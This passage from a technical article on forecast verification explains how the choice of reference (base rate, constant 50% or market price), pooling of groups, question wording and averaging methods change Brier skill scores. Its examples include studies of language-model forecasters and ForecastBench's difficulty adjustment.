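The true intervals are probably wider, because flares tend to cluster. Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, shows that ignoring such dependence makes confidence intervals too narrow, and that the error is larger for rarer events and for more accurate forecasts. He also found that the skill score is less sensitive to dependence than the raw Brier score, and that tests based on it detect skill more often. One likely reason is that a run of unexpected events worsens both the forecaster's score and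 the reference's.

The skill score is undefined if the sample contains no events. One simple remedy, Jeffreys smoothing, is to add half an event and half a non-event to the data. With no events in 20 cases, the base rate becomes 0.5/21 = 2.4%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses a smoothed base rate for the same horizon when its statistical models can't produce a forecast.

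### Language models against weak and strong references

Two studies from 2026 show how much the reference affects conclusions about AI forecasters. Li and colleagues compared language models with the base rate on up to 1,502 Polymarket questions. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. According to the paper, the Claude models date from the second half of 2025 and the Qwen models from 2024, so the results don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

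| Model | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Skill against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 15% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 14% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 13% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 11% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −8% | 6% |

The base-rate forecast had a Brier score of 0.216 (0.217 on the smaller set of questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered). The smaller Qwen model did worse than this forecast but better than a constant forecast of 50%. Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the same questions they scored, which gives the reference forecast the benefit of hindsight, but with more than 1,000 questions that advantage is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

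The training data for some of the Claude models may have included answers to the questions. Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as new to the models, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models. Opus 4.1, the only one with an earlier cutoff, had the best score, so there is no sign that any leaked answers helped the others much. More importantly, Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, a limitation they acknowledge.

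Tiwari and colleagues used a much stronger reference. They collected 4,974 resolved questions with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. They also recalibrated these forecasts using earlier outcomes, so that a language model could not gain credit just by correcting a known bias. They tested open language models from 2024 and 2025, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, which answered without searching for information.

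| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the external forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated external forecast | 0.0757 | 0 |
| Best single language model | 0.0946 | −25% |
| External forecast and models combined | 0.0732 | +3.4% |

The best model's Brier score is about half that of the Claude models in the Polymarket study, but its skill score is negative. The two studies used different questions, models and references, so these scores don't show which models were better.

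A model that loses to the external forecast can still improve it. Let g be the external forecast, f the model's forecast and o the outcome. A combined forecast moves g towards f by a fraction λ:

h = g + λ(f − g)

Its Brier score is

BS(g) + 2λ × mean((f − g)(g − o)) + λ² × mean((f − g)²)

Moving the external forecast slightly towards the model improves the score if the middle term is negative, that is, if the model tends to be below the external forecast when that forecast is too high and above it when it is too low. Setting λ to 1 gives the model's own score, so the middle term is negative whenever the model's score is higher than the external forecast's by less than the mean squared disagreement between them. For example, if the external forecast scores 0.08, the model scores 0.10 and the mean squared disagreement is 0.03, the best λ is 1/6 and the combined score is about 0.079.

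Tiwari and colleagues learned such weights from resolved questions, separately for each source. The gain of 3.4% has a 95% interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. On 1,173 later questions they had set aside, the gain was similar, but the interval included zero. The gain also depended on the source. It was 0.0037 on Manifold, a play-money market, and only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it could easily be chance. Across markets and crowds, the models received less weight where more people took part.

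### The market price as a moving reference

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* argues for using the market price as the reference when forecasts come from different time horizons. An event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it resolves, so raw Brier scores mix the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the question. The market price at the time of each forecast roughly measures that difficulty. A base rate for the same horizon can't measure it for individual questions, because it doesn't reflect the news about each one.

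The paper's benchmark, Prophet Arena, tests models on events from Kalshi. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, the market had a Brier score of 0.187, and GPT-5, the best of five highlighted models, had 0.184. With the market as the reference, GPT-5's skill score is 1.6%, well within the margin of error. Llama-4-Scout had a Brier score of 0.219, which gives a skill score of −17%. The paper excludes forecasts from the last three hours, when access to live information matters more than reasoning.

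Prophet Arena shows the models the latest prices, so a model could get a skill score of zero by copying them. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) withholds the price for this reason. It reports that models that see the price all converge on it without reliably beating it, so the comparison tests copying. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing their models the external forecast roughly halved what the models could add to it.

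Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) also withheld the market price from the models in *TimeSeek*. They tested ten models from 2025 and early 2026, with web search, at five points in the life of each of 150 Kalshi markets. The table gives the skill of three of the models against the market price at the time.

| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
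| 1% | +17% | +9% | −8% |
| 25% | +6% | −10% | −25% |
| 50% | −14% | −34% | −37% |
| 75% | −17% | −60% | −51% |
| 99% | −83% | −96% | −73% |

All ten models were far behind the market by the end. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades and late prices contain much more information. They give no confidence intervals. The markets ran for between 2 and 337 days, so the rows don't correspond to fixed horizons.

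A small difference in Brier score can also produce a large negative skill score. When the market price was within ten points of 0% or 100%, Claude's skill score was −69%. If such prices are calibrated, the market's expected Brier score is below 0.09, so Claude's was at most about 0.06 worse. When the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude's skill score was +30%, and its Brier score was about 0.07 better than the market's. Prices in that range give little information about the outcome, so the comparison is nearly the same as one with a constant 50% forecast.

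Beating a good market by much is difficult. *Foresight Arena* uses Murphy's decomposition to show that, if the market is almost perfectly calibrated, a forecaster's advantage is how much more resolution the forecaster has than the market, minus the forecaster's own miscalibration. The paper puts a realistic advantage at 0.01 to 0.03, which would be a skill score of 8% to 25% against a market with a Brier score of 0.12.

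A poorly calibrated market is easier to beat. In Prophet Arena, all five highlighted models had a lower calibration error than the market, which could explain part of any advantage they had over it. Prices also reflect the cost of tying up money, as with the Polymarket contract that traded at 96 cents although the outcome was nearly certain. A forecaster who says 100% there beats the market without knowing anything more about the event. Recalibrating the price before using it as the reference, as Tiwari and colleagues did, removes some of this false skill.

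Skill against a market measures added information, not accuracy. A forecast that matches an excellent market gets zero, and so does one that matches a useless market. To recover accuracy relative to the base rate, we also need the market's own skill. If S is the forecaster's skill against the market and M is the market's skill against the base rate, the forecaster's skill against the base rate is

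1 − (1 − S)(1 − M)

Lee and colleagues don't report the market's skill against the base rate, but suppose it was 5% just after the market opened and 80% just before it closed. Claude's skill against the base rate would then have risen from 21% to 63%, even though its skill against the market fell from 17% to −83%.

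## Mixed question sets: pooling, wording and weights

Most collections of forecasts mix places, subjects or time horizons with different base rates. Suppose half the questions are about a town where it rains on 10% of days, and half are about a town where it rains on 90%. A forecaster who knows only these two rates forecasts 10% every day in the first town and 90% in the second. The Brier score in each town is 0.09, the same as the base-rate forecast's, so the skill score in each is zero. But across both towns it rains on half the days, and a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Against that reference, the same forecasts have a skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64%.

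### Where the extra skill comes from

Let group k make up a share w_k of the questions and have a base rate of π_k, and let π be the base rate of the whole set. The algebra behind Murphy's decomposition works for groups of questions as well as for groups of equal forecasts, and gives

π(1 − π) = Σ w_k π_k(1 − π_k) + Σ w_k(π_k − π)²

The pooled reference score is the average reference score within the groups plus the variance of the base rates. For the two towns, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. A forecaster who knows the groups' base rates and nothing else avoids the second term, and so gets a pooled skill score of

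M = (variance of the base rates)/(π(1 − π))

which is 0.16/0.25 = 64% here. If the forecaster also beats the groups' own reference scores by a share S, the pooled skill score is 1 − (1 − S)(1 − M). With M at 64%, raising S from zero to 20% raises the pooled score only from 64% to 71%. Pooling therefore inflates everyone's skill and also shrinks the differences between forecasters.

Pooling time horizons has the same effect. In the earlier mix of one-year and five-year questions, a forecaster who knows only the two base rates has a pooled skill score of 0.12. The doctors' forecasts for dying cancer patients show a larger effect. Averaged over the six horizons, 76% of patients survived and the doctors' Brier score was 0.1005. Against a single reference forecast of 76%, their skill score would be 0.45, higher than at any individual horizon. With a separate base rate for each horizon, the average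 reference score is 0.145 and the skill score is 0.31.

Measures built from hits and false alarms don't solve this problem, even though they don't depend on the base rate within a single group. Across the two towns, the forecaster gave a 90% chance of rain on 90% of the rainy days and 10% of the dry days. The pooled Peirce score is therefore 0.80 and the pooled ROC area is 0.90, although within each town they are 0 and 0.50.

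Whether the extra skill is false depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Someone can know that one town is wetter than the other without being good at forecasting the weather. On a site with questions about elections, wars and product launches, however, nobody gives forecasters a list of base rates, so part of their task is to tell unlikely events from close contests. How the analyst groups the questions determines how much of this knowledge counts as skill.

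### Two islands with unpredictable weather

In *Measuring forecast skill* (2006), Hamill and Juras showed how pooling misleads meteorologists. In 2000, Hamill had already published an ROC curve that made five-day wind forecasts look much better than experience suggested, and Juras had questioned the high skill reported for some rain forecasts.

Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where the weather can't be forecast. The daily maximum temperature varies around α on one island and around −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The event is a maximum above zero. Each day's forecast comes from 100 random draws from that island's climate, so it contains no information about that day. They simulated 40,000 days for each value of α. The true skill is always zero, but the pooled Brier skill score rose as the difference between the islands' climates grew. The table gives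 the values that the formula for M implies.

| α | Base rates on the two islands | Pooled skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 15% |
| 1 | 84% and 16% | 47% |
| 2 | 98% and 2% | 91% |

(Using 100 random draws instead of the exact base rates lowers these values by at most one percentage point.)

Their second example shows that pooling also changes how much each group counts. The event is now a temperature above 2. Forecasts on island 1 are still worthless, while those on island 2 have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperatures. Hamill and Juras then increased the standard deviation of temperatures on island 2 from 1 to 3, which raised the event's frequency there from about 3% to 26%.

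The figures are for the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts. Its numerator is the number of hits minus the number expected by chance, and its denominator is the total number of hits, misses and false alarms minus that same expected number. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and random forecasts score about 0.

| Standard deviation on island 2 | Island 1 | Island 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
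| 1 | −0.002 | 0.420 | 0.193 |
| 3 | −0.002 | 0.533 | 0.499 |

In the first row the pooled score is close to the average for the two islands. In the second row it is nearly the same as island 2's score, because that island now accounts for more than 98% of the hits. The pooled Brier skill score also rose. If the good forecasts had been for the island where the event is rare, pooling would have understated the average skill. Hamill and Juras write that overstatement is more common in practice.

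Hamill and Juras also used real weather, again with the equitable threat score. Their data covered January and February from 1979 to 2003, and the event was more than 5 mm of precipitation in 24 hours at points on a grid covering the contiguous United States. Pooling all the points gave a score of about 0.415. When they sorted the points into six groups by how often the event happened there and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size, they got about 0.28. Scores were highest in the south-east and along the west coast, where heavy precipitation is common, and these places dominated the pooled score.

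They first recommend calculating skill separately for groups with similar base rates. For anyone who needs a single number, they give two formulas. One divides the average Brier score by the average of the groups' own reference scores, which removes the false skill in the first example but not the uneven weighting in the second. The other calculates a skill score for each group and averages them, which corrects both problems.

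Another remedy is to change the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for example by asking whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median. This could also work across time horizons, if an analyst asked whether a share price will rise over one month by more than its median past one-month change, and then did the same for one year. But as Hamill and Juras acknowledge, the new question may not be the one the researcher wanted to answer.

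Small groups also have imprecise base rates, and one extreme group can distort an average of skill scores. Hamill and Juras recommend running the base-rate forecasts themselves through the whole calculation to check that their skill is zero.

### Rewording the questions

Groups based on place or horizon are easy to identify, but a set of questions can also contain hidden groups that depend only on wording. If a set asks whether each of 100 bills will pass this year and ten do, always forecasting 10% scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.08 has a skill score of 11%.

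Now reword half of the questions to ask whether the bill will fail to pass, and change each forecast on them from f to 1 − f. The squared errors stay the same, because

((1 − f) − (1 − o))² = (f − o)²

The Brier score is therefore still 0.08. But if five of the ten successful bills are among the reworded questions, 45 of those questions now resolve yes, along with five of the others. The yes-rate becomes 50%, which raises the reference score to 0.25 and the skill score to 68%, even though the forecaster has expressed the same beliefs about every bill.

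| Questions reworded | Yes-rate | Reference score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.090 | 11% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.148 | 46% |
| 20 | 26% | 0.192 | 58% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.250 | 68% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.090 | 11% |

(The reworded questions include a tenth of the successful bills in the second row and a fifth in the third.)

Rewording half of the questions recreates the pooling problem, because it produces one group with a base rate of 10% and another with 90%, like the two towns. Rewording just ten questions quadruples the skill score.

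A set's yes-rate is a meaningful reference only if "yes" means the same kind of thing in every question. In the survival study, "yes" always means that a patient is alive on a given date. But if sports questions ask whether the first-named team will win, and the order of the names is arbitrary, "yes" has no consistent meaning. The questions should also share a time horizon and be similar enough that someone could have roughly estimated the rate beforehand.

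One way to test a reference is to check whether its score stays the same when a question is reworded as its negation. If the reference is based on 10% of bills passing, its forecast changes from 10% to 90%, so the score stays the same. Applying the yes-rate of a mixed set to every question fails this test, because a question and its negation get the same probability. A constant 50% passes because 50% for "yes" implies 50% for "no". The market price passes too, since a price of 30% for "yes" implies 70% for "no".

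Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, discuss recoding the answers so that one always means the status quo continues. For a question about war between two countries, the status quo answer would be that no war breaks out. If changes are rare, this coding keeps the yes-rate low and so makes the base-rate reference harder to beat. The analyst must choose the coding before the outcomes are known, because anyone who labelled every actual outcome "no" in hindsight would get a perfect reference. The method also doesn't suit questions with no obvious status quo, which may include those whose answers are ranges of a stock index.

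### Shuffling the answers

Merkle and Hartman wanted to measure calibration and discrimination in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, where questions had between two and five possible answers. Murphy's decomposition requires a base rate for each answer, but the proportion of questions on which "answer A" came true is meaningless if A is just whichever answer was listed first.

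The tournament's scoring was a further complication. Competitors updated their forecasts daily, and the organisers averaged the daily Brier scores for each question before averaging over the questions. A question that stayed open for 200 days therefore counted as much as one that stayed open for ten, but each daily forecast on it counted a twentieth as much. The weight of one daily forecast is

1/(number of questions × days the question was open)

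Murphy's formula still works with such weights. The sum of the weights in each group of equal forecasts replaces that group's share of forecasts, n_k/N. The event frequency in each group and the overall base rate must use the same weights for the three parts to add up to the weighted Brier score.

To deal with the arbitrary labels, Merkle and Hartman shuffle the order of the answers within every question, carry out the decomposition, and average the results over many repetitions. Shuffling doesn't affect the Brier score, but it gives every possible labelling the same influence on the components of the score. They add dummy answers, each with a forecast probability of zero, to questions with fewer than five answers.

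They tested the method on four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions, using Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

System 1 had the best discrimination but the worst Brier score, because it was the worst calibrated. The two systems with the best Brier scores differed significantly in discrimination, according to the paper's 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050. But that interval comes from reshuffling the answers, so it reflects how much the choice of labels matters and not the uncertainty from having only 76 questions.

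The uncertainty term (UNC) was 0.769 for all four systems, which would imply a skill score of 58% for System 2. The 58% isn't a suitable measure of skill because the dummy answers inflate UNC. Equal odds on the real answers would have scored less than 0.6.

Even without dummy answers, shuffling yes-or-no questions tends to move the base rate towards 50%, whatever the questions are about, as Merkle and Hartman note. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance for each of the 100 bills then gets about 0.16 for discrimination and a skill score of about 64%. The result no longer depends on the wording, but the forecaster gets credit for knowing that most bills fail. Merkle and Hartman suggest keeping the original labels for any subset of questions that share the same answers, which would preserve the base rate of the bills.

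The method compares only forecasters who answered the same questions at the same times. It can't correct for forecasters choosing easier questions.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Even with a suitable reference for each group, the ranking of forecasters can depend on how the groups are combined. One can average the Brier scores and the reference scores and then calculate one skill score from the two averages, or calculate each group's skill score and then average those.

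Paleka and colleagues give an example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who knows only these rates gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, or 0.149 overall. Suppose Anna predicts every outcome in the second group perfectly but forecasts 50% on every question in the first. Her overall score is 0.125. Ben forecasts 5% on every question in the second group but scores 0.15 on the first, so his overall score is 0.099.

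| Method | Base rates only | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled base rate (27.5%) | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| Average the scores, then divide | 0 | 16% | 34% |
| Average the two skill scores | 0 | 50% | 20% |

The first method wrongly credits skill to someone who knows only the base rates. The other two avoid that but rank the forecasters differently. Paleka and colleagues use the example to argue that an average Brier score favours forecasters who do well on questions with even odds. Dividing the average score by the average reference score has the same bias, because the average reference score is the same for all three forecasters.

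Paleka and colleagues go too far when they write that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for an inability to distinguish events with a 40% chance from those with a 60% chance. Making that distinction improves the Brier score by only 0.01, while perfect foresight about events with a 5% base rate improves it by 0.0475. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the claim holds only for base rates below about 1%. Ben's improvement is also much larger than the 0.01 gained by distinguishing 40% from 60%. To achieve it with two well-calibrated forecasts used equally often, he must forecast about 82% and 18%.

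To see why the methods disagree, let U_k be the reference score of group k and S_k the skill score on it. Averaging before dividing gives

1 − (Σ w_k BS_k)/(Σ w_k U_k) = (Σ w_k U_k S_k)/(Σ w_k U_k)

The pooled skill score is also an average of the groups' skill scores, but it weights each group by its number of questions times its reference score. In the example, the even questions get 84% of the weight and the rare ones 16%. A simple average of the skill scores gives each group 50%, so a squared error on a rare question counts 0.25/0.0475, or about 5.3, times as much as the same squared error on an even question.

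Both methods are proper if the reference scores and the groups' weights are fixed in advance. Each combined score is then a constant minus a sum of Brier scores with fixed positive weights, so honest forecasts give the best expected result on every question. Properness therefore doesn't help in choosing between the methods. If the reference scores are computed from the outcomes, neither method is exactly proper. Averaging skill scores is then riskier, because each group's reference score is noisier than the overall one. In a group of 50 questions with a true event rate of 5%, one event gives a reference score of 0.02 and five events give 0.09. There is also about a 1 in 13 chance of no events, in which case the group's skill score is undefined.

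Averaging skill scores also gives bad forecasts of rare events a lot of influence. Suppose the desert forecaster from earlier, who had a skill score of −4.05, also makes perfect forecasts for the town where it rains half the time. With equal numbers of days in each place, averaging the two skill scores gives −1.53 and averaging the Brier scores before dividing gives 0.81, but neither number describes this forecaster well.

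Averaging Brier scores before dividing makes sense if an error of a given size does equal harm on every question. It is also more stable, which makes it the better choice when groups are small. Averaging each group's skill score is better for finding out whether someone is good across several subjects or time horizons, since an unpredictable subject then doesn't dominate the result. It requires enough events in every group, and even then each skill score depends on its group's base rate. If rare events matter more because they are disasters, the analyst can give them more weight directly instead of relying on the weights a ratio happens to produce.

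For the doctors' forecasts, the choice hardly matters. Averaging the six skill scores gives 0.33, while averaging before dividing gives 0.31. A table with a separate skill score for each horizon is more informative than either figure.

### ForecastBench subtracts difficulty

All of these methods assume that the forecasters answered the same questions or that the questions can be sorted into groups with known base rates. Neither is true of ForecastBench. Its best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, answered one set of questions in July 2024, while new AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. The benchmark therefore estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's squared error, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

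Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark measures the difficulty of each of these questions by the squared error of the market's forecast. Dominus, who read the code in August 2026, found that the benchmark uses the market price on the day the forecasts are due. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. The benchmark then adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596, and converts the result to the Brier Index.

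The other half are questions generated from data series, such as whether an inflation rate will have risen by a certain date. They have no market price, so ForecastBench uses a statistical model called two-way fixed effects:

squared error = forecaster's level + question's difficulty + noise

The model jointly estimates a level for each forecaster and a difficulty for each question. Here is a small example with two forecasters and three questions.

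| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.04 | 0.20 | not answered | 0.12 |
| Forecaster B | not answered | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A's raw average is less than half of B's, but on the only question both answered, B's squared error is lower by 0.04. In the model, B is therefore ahead by 0.04, and A's lower average is due to question 1 being easy and question 3 being hard.

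With one shared question, this is fragile. On the real benchmark, many forecasters link the question sets, but the links can be indirect. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so according to Bastani and colleagues, comparing them relied entirely on other models that had answered questions from both periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also objected that the comparison is not head-to-head, although it called the adjustment a serious attempt to solve the problem.

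The method just described applies to the "tournament" leaderboard, where AI systems may use any tools. Another leaderboard, for models without tools or market prices, uses fixed effects for both kinds of questions. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

### What subtraction does and doesn't correct

Subtracting a question's difficulty solves the pooling and wording problems for market questions. A forecaster gets no credit for knowing that an event is unlikely if the market price already reflects it. Rewording a question as its negation changes neither the forecaster's squared error nor the market's. The superforecasters' skill score on their 57 market questions is 67% against a constant 50% forecast, but 17% against the market.

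Calculating a separate skill score for each question encourages dishonest forecasts. The plain difference that Wheatcroft recommends avoids this problem. The market's squared error on a question depends on the outcome but not on the forecaster's answer, so subtracting it leaves the incentive to be honest unchanged.

Subtracting the market's score, like dividing by a shared reference score, doesn't change the ranking when everyone answered the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirms this for language models in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also proves that subtracting the market's squared error before fitting a two-way fixed-effects model changes nothing, because that model's difficulty terms absorb it. The subtraction is therefore useful mainly for comparing forecasters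 who answered different questions, and it works even when they have no questions in common.

But subtraction keeps the result in units of squared error, so questions with uncertain outcomes still have the most influence. In Paleka and colleagues' example, Anna's perfect foresight about rare events would improve her adjusted score by 0.024, while Ben's better forecasts on even-odds questions would improve his by 0.050. Ben comes out ahead, as he does when one averages before dividing. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are well calibrated, a perfect forecaster's advantage over the market on these questions would average less than 0.05 per question, compared with 0.25 on a question priced at 50%.

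The adjustment also assumes that a harder question raises everyone's squared error by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. This is partly expected, because cautious forecasters lose less than the market when the market is confidently wrong. But Dominus also sorted the questions by price, which doesn't depend on the outcome, and found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A set with more uncertain questions can therefore make a forecaster look better than they are, even after the adjustment. The superforecasters don't seem to have benefited from this, since their lead grew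 slightly, by 0.0006, when Dominus corrected for their mix of questions.

The published index also changes as new questions resolve, because they change the average difficulty that the benchmark adds back. That average rose by 37% in the four months to August 2026, which lowered the superforecasters' index on market questions from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable, but adjusted scores on market questions are.

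Still, the adjustment greatly improves on raw scores when forecasters answer different questions. According to Dominus, the institute simulated forecasters of known ability and measured how well several scores recovered their true ranking. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

Psychologists have proposed a more flexible approach based on item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare people who sat different exams. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, estimate each forecaster's expertise together with properties of each event, including its difficulty and how sharply it separates better forecasters from worse ones. A question therefore no longer has to affect every forecaster equally.
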